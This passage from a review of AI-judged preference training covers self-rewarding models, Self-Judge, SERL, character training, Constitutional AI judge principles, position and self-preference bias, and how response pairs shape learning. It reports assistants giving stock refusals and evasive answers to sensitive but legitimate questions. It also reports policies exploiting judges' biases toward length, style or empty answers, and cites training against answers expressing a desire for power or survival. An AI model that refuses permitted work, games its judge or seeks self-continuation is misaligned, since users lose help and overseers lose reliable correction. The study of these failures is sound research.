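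Clamping discards information about how strong each preference is. When nearly every verdict is close to 0 or 1, nearly every clamped label is 0.4 or 0.6, and a trivial preference counts as much as an overwhelming one. Clamping also limits the gap in Bradley-Terry scores only between the two answers being compared. If A beats B and B beats C, both with labels of 0.60, the gap between A and C is 0.81. So one kind of answer can still end up far above another if there are enough kinds in between.

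Bai and colleagues describe these effects but report no measurements of them. They also used different models for the reasoning judge and the soft labels, so the two kinds of label didn't come from otherwise identical runs.

### Grading answers one at a time

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used a single model as both policy and judge, and replaced the judge with the newly trained model after each round. They first fine-tuned Meta's pretrained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. A model had written the example grades, but they kept only those that ranked the answers as people had.

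In each round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded them separately. The rubric adds up to five points, the first for giving some relevant information and the last for an expert answer tailored to the question. The grades varied from one attempt to the next, so the model graded every answer three times and the software took the average. The answer with the highest grade became the winner in a DPO pair, and the one with the lowest became the loser. If the two grades were equal, the software dropped the pair. The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

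The judge in this design grades each answer separately. The rubric makes it hard for an empty answer to win, because a bare "I don't know" gives no information and should earn no points on most questions. However, DPO uses only the order of the two grades, so a pair graded 5 and 0 gets the same hard label as a pair graded 4.3 and 4.

Yuan and colleagues measured progress on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 chose between the model's answers and those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model won 9.9% of the time before self-training, 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. The researchers also favoured the later versions when they judged answers to 50 instructions blind. The gains were smallest in mathematics and reasoning, which suggests self-training mostly taught the model to make better use of what it already knew. The answers more than doubled in length, which may explain some of the wins.

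The model also got better at judging. Its grades agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs before it was trained on the grading examples and on 78.7% afterwards. Two rounds of self-training raised agreement to 80.4% and then 81.7%, even though they included no grading examples. Most of the improvement therefore came from the 1,630 grading examples, which had been filtered using human rankings.

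A grade out of five is coarse, and Yuan and colleagues noticed that many answers received a 4. In *IPO* (Implicit Preference Optimization), Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025) replaced the grade with a probability. They showed the judge a prompt and one answer, asked a yes-or-no question about the answer, and divided the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". In one example, they asked whether a short program for computing Fibonacci numbers was correct. A correct program scored 0.67 and a faulty one 0.35.

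Garg and colleagues compared the two methods on RewardBench, using eight models with at most 8 billion parameters. The better answer received the higher "Yes" probability in 60 to 78% of pairs, depending on the model. With grades out of five, it received the higher grade in only 17 to 50%. Those figures are below chance largely because the models often gave both answers the same grade, which counted as a failure. All eight models were also much smaller than the one Yuan and colleagues trained to grade. With the yes-or-no method, one model's accuracy fell from 78% to 58% when the question didn't suit the kind of prompt.

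To train the model, Garg and colleagues sampled four answers to each of 4,000 prompts and ran DPO on the answers with the highest and lowest "Yes" probabilities. This raised the AlpacaEval win rate of Mistral-7B-Instruct from 68.0% to 78.2%. Choosing the pairs with a separate preference model gave 77.4%, and choosing them by grades out of five gave 69.6%. On a test of following precise instructions, the score fell slightly, from 40.1 to 39.2. The average across all five benchmarks rose from 50.8 to 54.4. (The published table gives the starting model's average as 53.5, which doesn't match its five scores.) Each result comes from a single run on 500 questions per benchmark, so the lead over the separate preference model is well within the noise, but the ten-point gain on AlpacaEval is too large to be explained by noise.

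### Choosing between two answers

Because of position bias, Garg and colleagues avoided asking the judge to pick the better of two answers. *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) does ask for a choice, but its method, Self-Judge, shows each pair in both orders and averages the probabilities to counter the bias.

Lee and colleagues first used human comparisons to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, both to write the answers people had preferred and to pick those answers from pairs. They then made two copies, froze one as the judge, and trained the other as the policy. The policy sampled two answers to a prompt, the judge chose one, and they updated the policy with DPO. Later comparisons used answers from the updated policy, so the judge always compared the kind of text the policy was then producing.

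On AlpacaEval, Self-Judge won 44.9% of the time against an OpenAI model from 2022. DPO on the original human comparisons won 35.1%, and reinforcement learning with a separate preference model won 33.5%. Most of Self-Judge's advantage came from sampling new answers as the policy changed. Self-training with the same judge won only 28.6% when the answers came from a fixed dataset, and 32.0% when they came from the policy but weren't refreshed.

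The advantage nearly disappeared on a second dataset, UltraFeedback, where Self-Judge won 80.8% of the time and DPO 80.3%. GPT-4 had rated the training answers in that dataset and also judged AlpacaEval, so DPO may already have been learning directly from the evaluator's preferences, which would leave less for fresh comparisons to add.

The judge didn't have to be very accurate. In the first experiment it agreed with held-out human choices only about 68% of the time, barely more often than a separate preference model did. Its mistakes may largely have cancelled out, so we can't tell from this experiment what effect a consistent bias would have had.

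Lee and colleagues also tried using the judge's probability directly as a reward in reinforcement learning, which did worse than using a preference model. When they had the judge compare each answer with a blank one, the reward was always close to 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two answers that score 6 and 8 points above a blank would beat it 99.8% and 99.97% of the time, so their rewards would be almost identical, even though the better answer would beat the other 88% of the time.

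The blank answer can still be useful for sorting. In *Online Self-Preferring Language Models*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sampled several answers and ranked them by their probability of beating a blank. They paired the top answer with the bottom one, the second with the second from bottom, and so on. This produces some lopsided pairs and some close ones without comparing every answer with every other. They then used a frozen copy of the starting model to compare the answers in each pair and give a soft label, and trained the policy on these labels with a version of the DPO loss.

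Their main experiments used TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. On a summarization task, an outside preference model gave their policy an average score of 2.97, compared with 2.78 for reinforcement learning from human feedback and 2.24 for DPO on a fixed dataset. When they ran the same loop with hard labels on a helpful conversation task, the policy overfitted and did poorly. This is a cleaner test of soft labels than the one by Bai and colleagues because only the loss changed, though the model was very small.

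Before training on any human comparisons, TinyLlama judged answers about as well as chance, choosing the human-preferred one 45% of the time on helpfulness and 52% on summaries. Training the judge on 2% of the human data, fewer than 2,000 comparisons per task, raised these figures to 57% and 62%. The policies trained with this weak judge did about as well as those whose judge was trained on all the human data.

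Mistral-7B-Instruct could already choose the better summary 67% of the time, so Zhai and colleagues trained it without human comparisons. They sampled 21 answers to each of 200 prompts. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's summaries to the starting model's 95% of the time. The gain is large for so little data, but it covers one narrow task. Zhai and colleagues also observed that the judge tended to favour longer answers and that their models' answers grew longer.

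### Training the judge along with the policy

A frozen judge keeps the standard fixed, but it can't improve. In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B as policy and judge at the same time, with no human labels. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers, which make six pairs, and judged each pair four times, twice in each order. An answer's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won, adjusted so that answers didn't gain from being longer.

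This design needs no preference model, because win rates already give the same order as a Bradley-Terry fit when the judge compares every pair equally often. However, the training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two, answers that won 55% and 45% of their comparisons would get the same rescaled rewards as answers that won 100% and 0%, so the rescaling removes a difference that soft labels preserve.

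The judge received +1 for each verdict that agreed with the overall ranking and −1 for each that didn't. This rewards consistency, which is easy to measure without outside help, but a judge can be consistently wrong. A judge that always picked the less informative answer would agree with its own ranking every time and receive the full reward. Ou and colleagues also left out the KL penalty, so nothing in the objective kept the policy close to its starting point.

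Neither of these features caused visible trouble in Ou and colleagues' experiments, though the few dozen training steps they ran may be too few to reveal a slow drift in the judge's standard. Over those steps, the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 52.4% to 59.9%. When they applied the self-rewarding method to the same model, it reached only 51.3%, slightly below the starting point. This comparison disadvantages the older method, because they dropped its initial fine-tuning to keep out external signals. That fine-tuning included the human-filtered grading examples that had accounted for most of the judge's improvement in the original work.

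*AudioRSI* (2026) combines self-comparison with an external check to train models that reason about audio. For each question, the policy produces a group of reasoning paths, and a copy with the same weights compares them in pairs. A path's reward is its average result against the others plus a separate reward for the outcome. The comparisons can distinguish paths with the same outcome reward, such as a careful argument and a lucky guess that reach the same answer.

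The outcome reward should also make empty answers less attractive, because a path that ends in "I don't know" misses the reward for a correct answer. How well this works depends on the relative sizes of the two rewards, which *AudioRSI* weights equally. If a correct answer earned 1 and self-comparison earned between 0 and 1, a wrong answer that won every comparison would receive the same total reward as a correct answer that lost them all.

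### Character training

Commercial developers have used self-ranking too. In June 2024, Anthropic described how it had trained the character of its assistant, Claude. According to the passage Simon Willison (2024) quotes, Claude first generated user messages relevant to a character trait, such as questions about values. With the traits in view, it then wrote several answers to each message and ranked them by how well they fit its character. Anthropic trained a preference model on the rankings.

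This relies less on human data than the original Constitutional AI pipeline, where people wrote many of the prompts and made all the helpfulness comparisons. A first-person account in RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes the method as Constitutional AI "without any human data". But Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just published research on how to give AI a personality* quotes Anthropic as saying the process relied on researchers closely checking how each trait changed the model's behaviour.

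A ranking of four answers implies six pairwise comparisons, so it gives more data than a single choice. Those comparisons can't form a cycle, even if the judge would have produced one when shown the answers two at a time. A ranking alone also doesn't show how strong each preference is. Anthropic may have handled strength in some other way, but *Character training induces motivation clarification* points out that the exact details of the method are still not public.

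One of the traits concerned AI sentience. Anthropic had previously trained models to say that they weren't sentient or to avoid the subject. For Claude's character, it instead used a statement that such questions are hard to settle and remain very uncertain. An answer that explains this uncertainty fits the trait and should rank first, so a reasoned "I don't know" is the intended result here. If the same tone spread to questions with known answers, the ranking step might not catch it, because Claude ranks answers only by how well they fit the traits. The researchers would have to look for this in their own checks.

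A public version of character training uses no judge. As Interconnects describes it, a teacher model, GLM-4.5-Air, writes answers with a description of the desired personality in its prompt, and the model being trained answers the same requests without that description. DPO then treats the teacher's answer as the preferred one in each pair. This removes the risk that a judge will favour empty answers, but the model being trained will also learn any of the teacher's habits that are unrelated to the personality.

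Anthropic has since reported good results from other kinds of training data. In a 2026 post on its alignment research, it said that training on examples of good behaviour was often not enough. Its best methods included teaching Claude to explain why some actions were better than others and training it on fuller descriptions of its character. Documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, although they looked nothing like the tests. None of these methods requires a model to compare its own answers, but developers can combine them with methods that do.

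### Comparing answers without training

After training, a model can also compare its own answers to choose which one to give. Lee and colleagues had their trained model write 16 answers to a prompt and then judge them in a knockout tournament. This takes 15 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 120. The tournament raised the AlpacaEval win rate of the UltraFeedback model from 80.8% to 84.5%.

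The gain was larger with a better judge. Lee and colleagues trained another version to judge by specific principles and explain its choices, which raised its agreement with the dataset's labels from 80.5% to 84.0%. With this version, the tournament raised the win rate from 80.0% to 88.4%. The model gave its verdict before its explanation, so the explanation couldn't push the verdict's probability toward 0 or 1 the way written reasoning had for Bai and colleagues.

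A knockout tournament can eliminate a good answer after one mistaken verdict. One mistake matters less when a Bradley-Terry model is fitted to repeated comparisons, because the fit combines all the verdicts on an answer and can estimate how uncertain its score is. Software can then run more comparisons on the answers that might be best, ask the model to improve on the leaders, and add the new answers to the pool. This search needs no preference model or answer key, and it doesn't change the model's weights.

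That last property limits the damage a poor judge can do. A judge that favours "I don't know" can select it only when the model has written it as a candidate, and selecting it doesn't make the model more likely to write it again. In a training loop, however, each selection does make the reply more likely, so the judge can select it in more of the later comparisons.

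## How does the wording of the judge's question change what is learned?

In two 2022 papers, Anthropic asked its human judges different questions, and the difference affected which assistants looked harmless. Workers for the first paper judged only harm, while those for the second also had to mark down evasive answers.

### Two instructions to human workers

For the first paper, Bai and colleagues let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Workers trying to provoke harmful responses picked the more harmful one at each turn, and the conversation continued from that response. The researchers collected about 44,000 of these comparisons. Early in the project, many of the assistants they trained gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive.

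The samples in *Constitutional AI* also include stock refusals. When asked why prisons are full of Black and Brown people, the assistant trained on human comparisons replied, "Sorry, I cannot respond to this content". The assistant trained on AI feedback described racial disparities in arrests, sentencing and legal defence.

Bai and colleagues gave two explanations for the refusals. The first is that refusing is easier to learn than being helpful. The policy only has to recognise a harmful request, and once it refuses there is little left to improve. Consistent with this, the policy's scores on harmful prompts were near the top of the range in the comparison data, while its scores on ordinary requests were unremarkable.

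The second explanation is that the researchers had asked workers to choose the *more* harmful response. In a single pair, this shouldn't matter much, because picking the worse response also identifies the better one. But each conversation continued from the worse response, so after the first turn the data contained examples of what to avoid and almost no good replies. A good reply might explain why a request was harmful and try to talk the user out of it, which the researchers called "hostage negotiation". When early versions of the experiment asked for the least harmful response instead, workers found it confusing to choose that response while trying to provoke harm, and they often made mistakes.

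Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Under this instruction, workers judged the assistant trained on human comparisons of helpfulness and harm to be less harmless late in training, even though the model trained on harm ratings scored its answers as less and less harmful. Bai and colleagues suspect that the assistant was becoming more evasive, which the new instruction penalised and the harm ratings did not.

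This assistant's lead in harmlessness over one trained only to be helpful was much smaller than in the first paper, but Anthropic had also changed the company supplying its workers and improved its pretrained models. The decline within one training run is better evidence, because the same instruction applied to every version of the assistant.

The two papers don't quite agree about the original instruction. The main text of the second says the earlier workers chose the more harmless response, but a footnote says that asking for the more harmful one may also have caused the evasiveness. No experiment separates the two explanations.

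An instruction can also name a quality that judges don't check. Bai and colleagues told workers that "lying isn't helpful", but the workers often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work. A preference model trained on their choices made a similar mistake on a question about how US presidential elections work. It scored a response that confidently gave the total number of electors as 270 much higher than one that admitted to not knowing the answer. The total is 538, and 270 is the number needed to win. The researchers had written both responses by hand, which may explain part of the error, because the preference model had been trained only on text written by models. Still, "I don't know" can lose to a wrong answer if the judges care more about helpfulness than accuracy.

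### What a principle rewards

*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes a harmlessness prompt in which the judge considers whether a response is offensive or discriminatory, whether it helps with something dangerous or illegal, and whether it gives sensitive advice "without modesty or care". The judge then answers yes or no to whether the response is harmful. "I don't know" is harmless by all three criteria, whatever the user asked, because it has no content that could be offensive, illegal or reckless.

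For answers to Reddit posts, the same work instead has the judge predict which of two answers readers would upvote, after a reminder that people often upvote answers that are helpful, relevant or interesting. "I don't know" should rarely win that comparison.

A principle can favour caution even more directly. To discourage risk-seeking, Kundu and colleagues had the judge choose the response suggesting that the assistant is "cautious and happy to be conservative". They used this principle and three similar ones on 19,833 prompts. The principle makes sense for a prompt that asks the assistant to recommend high-risk strategies in a fluctuating market, but another prompt only asks it to explain the saying "no risk, no reward". Declining would arguably look more cautious than explaining the saying well, and the principle does not reward a good explanation.

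In one experiment in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) had the judge grade each response from 1 for "useless and dishonest" to 10 for "perfectly helpful and honest". They averaged the ten possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, and used the result directly as the reward. People preferred the trained policy to the starting model 66% of the time. An honest "I don't know" is hard to place on this scale because it may be useless without being dishonest.

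The wording of the final test matters too. In another experiment by Lee and colleagues, people rated 88% of responses harmless when the policy had learned from AI feedback, 76% when it had learned from human feedback, and 64% before reinforcement learning. The raters judged each response separately, and only on whether it was harmful. A stock refusal would count as a success, so these figures don't show whether the assistant was careful or just evasive.

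### Drawing principles at random

Bai and colleagues drew at random from 16 principles, none of which mentions evasion. The judge looks for a helpful response under three of them, and for the response that answers the user in a better manner under two more. The other eleven concern harm, ethics or tone. One of the eleven begins, "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?"

Drawing principles at random can weaken a preference for empty answers without reversing it. Suppose an empty answer beats a full one 95% of the time under each of the eleven principles and 20% of the time under each of the other five. Averaged over all 16, the empty answer wins 72% of the time. The preference model then learns a score gap of 0.92 in favour of the empty answer, instead of the 2.94 it would learn from the eleven alone. At these rates, the full answer would win on average only if at least ten of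 the 16 principles favoured it.

The assistant that Bai and colleagues trained was "virtually never evasive", but the principles were not the only reason. The policy started from a model fine-tuned on revised answers that were rarely evasive, so probably few of the answers shown to the judge were empty. The preference model was also trained on human comparisons of helpfulness.

Bai and colleagues report that drawing from 16 principles made the preference model notably more robust than using one principle throughout, but they give no figures. In the earlier stage, where the model criticized and revised its answers, they measured the effect of adding principles and found no significant difference in how harmless the revisions were, though they expected more principles to make the answers more varied.

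They also reworded some principles because policies trained for too long could become harsh or add the same reassuring phrases to most replies. In one principle, they instructed the judge to avoid responses that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". The rewording seemed to improve the assistant's behaviour, but again they did not measure this. Only three of the 16 principles contain such a warning, so it applies to about 19% of the labels.

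Principles can also conflict. For questions about an AI's identity, one of Kundu and colleagues' four principles favours the response with "greater belief in the continuity of identity", while another favours responses that avoid implying that an AI has a persistent identity. If the judge follows both, many of the verdicts will cancel out, and the preference model will score the two kinds of response about equally even though each verdict was clear.

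Kundu and colleagues suggest that averaging over every principle for each pair might produce better data, but they didn't try it because of the cost. Averaging would have taken about 2.9 million judgments for the harmlessness comparisons in *Constitutional AI*. It would remove the randomness of drawing one principle, but it wouldn't change the average label or any bias toward empty answers.

Kundu and colleagues also kept the same prompts and answer pairs but replaced the principles about specific traits with general ones about the good of humanity. The resulting preference model was slightly worse at detecting the traits and better at detecting ordinary harm. Among preference models trained with the specific principles, larger ones were better at recognising the traits but agreed less often with people about which of two responses was more harmless.

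### Testing judge prompts against people

Lee and colleagues tested several ways of asking the same question, using PaLM 2 Large, an older Google model, as the judge. The short instructions essentially asked which response was better, and the detailed ones resembled the guidelines for human annotators. The table shows how often the judge and a person chose the same response.

| Judge prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
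|---|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Detailed instructions | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Short, with two worked examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Short, with written reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed, with written reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

The best prompt for each task improved on the short instructions by only 1.9, 1.3 and 2.7 percentage points. The paper's text gives the last figure as 1.7, which doesn't match its table. Each result comes from 3,000 to 4,000 comparisons, so sampling error alone is about 0.7 points, and some of the differences may be noise.

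With the short instructions, written reasoning helped on all three tasks. Worked examples helped only with harmlessness. On summaries, adding eight examples to the detailed instructions lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%. To check whether they had chosen poor examples, the researchers tried ten random ones, one at a time, with the short instructions, and none did better than no example. Averaging the verdicts from several sampled pieces of reasoning also lowered agreement, although Bai and colleagues had found a small gain from this on their own test.

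Changing the judge affected agreement more than changing the prompt did. With the best prompt for summaries, agreement fell from 78.0% to 62.7% when the smallest PaLM 2 model replaced the largest. But all the prompts in the table were reasonable ways of asking for the same thing, so the results don't show what happens when a developer changes what "better" means, as Anthropic did when it told workers to penalise evasion.

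Lee and colleagues then trained two summarization policies that differed only in the judge prompt used for the labels. The policy trained on labels from the better prompt, which combined detailed instructions with written reasoning, won significantly more often. Surprisingly, its preference model matched human judgments less often, 74.2% of the time compared with 77.9% for the other. Two policies are weak evidence about judge prompts in general, but they show that a preference model's accuracy can be a poor guide to how well the resulting policy performs.

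A judge can also have high average agreement with people and still be biased toward empty answers. If it wrongly prefers the empty answer in 2% of pairs, its agreement falls by only two percentage points, about the difference between two good prompts in this experiment. But because these mistakes all favor the empty answer, training can make that answer much more common.

### Rubrics

Yuan and colleagues found a much larger difference between two prompts for grading single answers. Both used a five-point scale. One described five levels of quality and had the judge pick one. The other had the judge add a point for each criterion the answer met. The same model agreed with human rankings on 26.6% of pairs with the first prompt and 65.1% with the second.

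The 26.6% is probably below chance because the judge often gave both answers the same grade, as in Garg and colleagues' tests. Yuan and colleagues call their experiment preliminary. The prompts also differed in the qualities they described, so the additive format may not explain all of the difference in results.

Rubrics have since become more common in training. Lambert describes rubric-based rewards as a recent way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers software can't check. A rubric can explicitly require content, whereas a judge asked only for the better or safer answer must decide how much content matters.

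But the criteria can create new problems. Yuan and colleagues' rubric gives no point for admitting that a question can't be answered, so a plausible made-up answer could score higher than an honest "I don't know". The prompt also tells the judge to use knowledge from web searches if needed, although their model couldn't search the web.

### Order effects

The order of the answers is also part of the judge's question. To test its effect, Lee and colleagues showed each pair of summaries twice, swapping their positions the second time. A judge that responded only to content would choose the same summary both times. PaLM 2 Large instead chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, compared with 21% for a smaller model and 56% for the smallest.

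A judge that chose at random would also repeat its position about half the time, but it would repeat the first and second positions equally often. When the models repeated a position, the smallest chose the second 99% of the time and the largest chose the first 94% of the time. A developer therefore can't assume that one model's bias will resemble another's.

The usual way to correct for answer order, as in Self-Judge, is to average the probabilities from both orders. Suppose a judge gives A a 92% chance of being better when A comes first and an 18% chance when it comes second. The average is 55%, so the contradictory verdicts become a weak preference for A.

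This average still favours the answer the judge prefers on content, but it can understate that preference. If the judge's log-odds for A are 0.5 on content alone, and the first position adds 2 to the log-odds of whichever answer occupies it, the result is almost exactly the two probabilities in the example. Without position bias, the judge would have given A a 62% chance. Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities would recover that figure, because the +2 and −2 cancel.

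Lee and colleagues asked the judge about each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities. Yuan and colleagues also asked in both orders when they used GPT-4 to compare finished models, and counted contradictory verdicts as ties. Either approach doubles the number of judgments. Showing each pair once, in random order, avoids the extra judgments, and position bias then adds noise without favouring either kind of answer overall. The bias does more harm if one kind of answer always comes first. For example, if a developer always put the original answer in position (A) and a more cautious rewrite in position (B), the preference model could learn to score caution higher only because the judge is biased towards (B).

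### Self-preference bias

Some judge prompts reward text that resembles the judge's own. In Yuan and colleagues' rubric, an answer can earn the third point whether or not it seems to come from an AI assistant, but to earn the fourth it must be "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective". A model that follows this rubric may mark down a good human answer for its style. The result would look like self-preference bias, even if the judge did not tend to favour its own text under other instructions.

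A judge's bias toward its own answers is hard to measure because those answers may really be better. One way is to have people compare the same pairs. If the judge chooses its own answer 70% of the time and people choose that answer 60% of the time, only the extra ten points need explaining. The judge may favour familiar wording, or it may give more weight than people do to a quality its own answers tend to have, such as thoroughness. In the second case, it should favour thorough answers by other authors just as much. Testing it on those answers would help separate the two causes, as would removing any mention of an AI assistant from the rubric.

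A judge can be useful even when it shares its weights with the policy. When Lee and colleagues had a judge grade helpfulness from 1 to 10, the judge was the same model as the starting policy, and human evaluators preferred the trained policy 66% of the time. On summaries, people preferred the trained policy to the starting model 68% of the time when the judge was the same size as the policy and 71% when it was much larger, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. These experiments don't measure self-preference bias, but if the judges had it, it didn't prevent the policies from improving by human standards.

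### Whether a preference survives rewording

Swapping the order of two answers is about the smallest change a developer can make to a judge prompt, and it doesn't change the question's meaning. Even PaLM 2 Large chose a different summary after the swap in 18% of pairs, so a single verdict is weak evidence of a stable preference.

Similar averages for two prompts don't show that the verdicts are stable either. The judge agreed with people on 76.1% of summaries with the short instructions and 77.4% with the detailed ones. The verdicts could differ on as few as 1.3% of pairs, if the judge made almost all the same mistakes with both prompts, or as many as 46.5%, if it made entirely different ones. A developer has to compare the verdicts pair by pair to find out.

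A judge may correctly pick one answer as "less harmful" and the other as "more helpful". But if its verdict changes when "less harmful" is reworded as "safer", or when the order of the two answers is swapped, the judge probably has no firm preference. A label near 50% would then describe its preference better than a confident win for either answer.

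## What makes a good set of prompts and response pairs?

Even with a well-worded question, a judge's choice between two answers can only reflect how they differ. If both answers open with an apology, the choice provides no information about apologies.

The Bradley-Terry loss shows this directly. Suppose a preference model scores an answer by adding up weighted features, such as its length and whether it apologizes. If the judge's label for A is *p*, the slope of the loss with respect to one feature's weight is

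(σ(*d*) − *p*) × (*f*(A) − *f*(B))

where *d* is the score gap and *f* is the amount of that feature in each answer. When both answers have the same amount, the slope is zero and the comparison leaves the weight alone. A real preference model also adjusts the features themselves, but it too learns only from the gap.

When two answers differ in several ways, the label doesn't show which difference mattered. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024) warn in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* that a model can then learn the wrong cue, especially from closely matched answers. For example, a long answer may win one comparison because it is thorough, and a short one may win the next because it is concise. The researchers had a language model write a reason for each verdict and trained the policy to predict the reason as well as the preference. With these reasons, DPO needed as little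 as a third of the data it needed without them.

### Answers from a smaller model

Kundu and colleagues tested whether it matters which model writes the answers. They trained three preference models, each with 175 billion parameters, to give lower scores to answers that express a desire for power, survival or similar things. All three used the same judge, principles and roughly 98,800 prompts, but the answer pairs for each came from a different partly trained assistant, with 6.4, 22 or 175 billion parameters.

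A test with about 1,000 questions for each of nine traits measured how often each preference model scored a harmless answer above a risky one. The preference model trained on the smallest assistant's answers consistently did best.

This is surprising, because larger models usually write better answers. Kundu and colleagues tentatively suggest that two answers from a smaller model are more likely to differ in meaning. For example, the model might accept being shut down in one answer and object in the other. Two answers from the largest model may make the same point in different words, so the judge has to choose based on phrasing, and the preference model learns patterns unrelated to the trait. The researchers had also stopped training the assistants early because longer training makes a model's answers less varied.

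Researchers tried to add variety by raising the 175-billion-parameter assistant's sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often it draws unlikely tokens, but this made a negligible difference. They think a higher temperature mostly changes the wording, not the ideas.

Kundu and colleagues call the explanation an open question, and they don't report how many pairs differed in meaning. Most of their test questions had "Yes" and "No" as the two answers, which suits a preference model trained on pairs with opposite meanings. They compared only the preference models and didn't train a policy on each one.

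### When no pair contains an empty answer

Contrast is hardest to get for answers the policy rarely writes. Suppose it responds twice to each of 10,000 answerable questions, and says "I don't know" 1% of the time. In each pair, neither response, one response or both responses can be "I don't know".

| Type of pair | Expected number | Effect of adding 5 to every empty answer's score |
|---|---|---|
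| Two informative answers | 9,801 | None |
| Two empty answers | 1 | None, because both scores rise together |
| One of each | 198 | The predicted win rate changes |

Only the 198 mixed pairs, 2% of the data, provide evidence about whether an informative answer should beat an empty one. If the judge prefers the informative answer in 70% of them, the best-fitting reward gap is 0.85. With so few comparisons, its standard error is about 0.16. When β = 0.1, an error of that size changes the best policy's odds of giving the informative answer over the empty one by a factor of almost five.

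Without the mixed pairs, a score of −10 for the empty answer fits the data as well as a score of +10. If cautious, polite wording often won in other pairs, "I'm afraid I don't know" could score highly even though no judge ever compared it with a real answer.

A developer can add the missing pairs by hand, pairing informative answers with empty ones and asking the judge to label them. The empty answers should vary in wording. If they all say "I don't know", the preference model may learn to give that sentence a low score but still score "I'm unable to comment on this" unreliably.

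### The mix of prompts

Mixed pairs also have to cover harmful, unanswerable and ordinary questions. The preference model takes the prompt as input, so it can learn when "I don't know" is the better response, but only if the data include all three kinds of question.

Suppose 80% of the mixed pairs come from harmful or unanswerable prompts, where the empty answer wins 90% of the time. The other 20% come from ordinary answerable questions, where it wins 10% of the time. A preference model that separated the two groups perfectly would score the empty answer 2.20 higher than the alternative in the first group and 2.20 lower in the second. A model that ignored the prompt would score it 1.05 higher everywhere, because the empty answer wins 74% of the time overall. Real preference models fall in between, and they will probably make the most mistakes on harmless questions that look dangerous, such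 as one about the safe dose of a medicine.

Leaving out the unanswerable questions causes the opposite problem. The preference model then has no examples of an honest "I don't know" being preferred to a made-up answer, and the policy may learn to guess.

The prompts used for reinforcement learning also need to match those in the preference model's comparisons. Kundu and colleagues used about 786,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Half were ordinary requests, a quarter tried to provoke harm, and a quarter concerned traits such as a desire for power. One of their preference models was trained on comparisons only for questions about such traits, so it scored responses to the other three quarters of the prompts without training data for those kinds of request.

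Prompts that the policy already handles well add little, because both answers tend to be good. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) noticed this in *HRLAIF* with harmful requests that their starting model already refused. They searched 14,000 harmful prompts, found about 1,000 that still got a harmful answer, and had the model write a harmless version of each answer to complete the pair. Adding these pairs cut the lowest rate of toxic answers from 0.61 to 0.31 per thousand, but the test had only about 6,500 prompts, so this was a drop from four toxic answers to two.

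### Fresh and stale answers

The policy changes during training, but the comparisons stay the same unless developers collect new ones. In the example above, suppose training raises the share of "I don't know" answers from 1% to 60%. A fresh set of pairs would now be 48% mixed, while the old set is still 2% mixed. The preference model would be scoring the policy's most common answer based on 198 comparisons collected when that answer was rare.

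This is one reason to take answers from the current policy, as in Self-Judge, where refreshing the answers accounted for most of the gain. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) reports that several variants of DPO also did better on answers from the model being trained than on answers from elsewhere. But the preference model that picked the winners favoured long answers, and the policies became wordier. Taking answers from the current policy keeps the comparisons relevant to it, but doesn't correct the preference model's biases.

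When the policy is weak, another model's answers can be better training data than its own. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), a lightly trained Mistral model improved more from pairs written by the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than from its own. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already been instruction-tuned, did better with their own pairs. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) likewise found that a model's own answers didn't always help it, and argues that the quality and diversity of the answers matter separately from who wrote them.

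Fresh sampling also stops helping once a policy has collapsed. If the policy outputs "I don't know" 99% of the time, only about 2% of new pairs contain one informative answer and one "I don't know", and in nearly all the rest both answers are "I don't know". The informative answers then have to come from somewhere else, such as an earlier version of the policy.

### Wrong labels

Random labelling errors shrink the gaps between responses' scores but keep the responses in the same order. If response A should beat response B 90% of the time and a tenth of the labels are reversed at random, A still wins 82% of the time, and the gap between their scores falls from 2.20 to 1.52. But errors that consistently favour one kind of response can reverse the order.

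Li and colleagues found that an AI judge's errors depended heavily on the kind of prompt. Their judge was GPT-3.5, which is now an old model. People checked 500 of its labels in each main category, leaving out ties.

| Prompts | Correct labels, direct comparison | Correct labels, after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 48% | 82% |
| Mathematics | 56% | 80% |
| Open questions | 78% | 78% (method unchanged) |
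| Other tasks | 57% | 57% (method unchanged) |

On multiple-choice questions the judge did no better than chance, but it systematically favoured detailed, well-presented answers, so the preference model learned about style. This affected the trained policy's answers. On 240 prompts, people preferred them to the starting model's 58% of the time but rated only 140 of them satisfactory, compared with 151 before training.

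The fix used known correct answers. Software ranked any response with the right final answer above any with a wrong one. When both responses were right, the judge compared only their reasoning, and when both were wrong, the pair counted as a tie and had no effect on training. After this change, people rated 156 answers satisfactory, five more than for the starting model, which is well within the noise. The benchmark results are clearer. After 360 training steps, the average score on four tests had dropped from 47.3 to 39.4 with the original labels but was still 47.3 with the corrected ones. Both models got worse with longer training.

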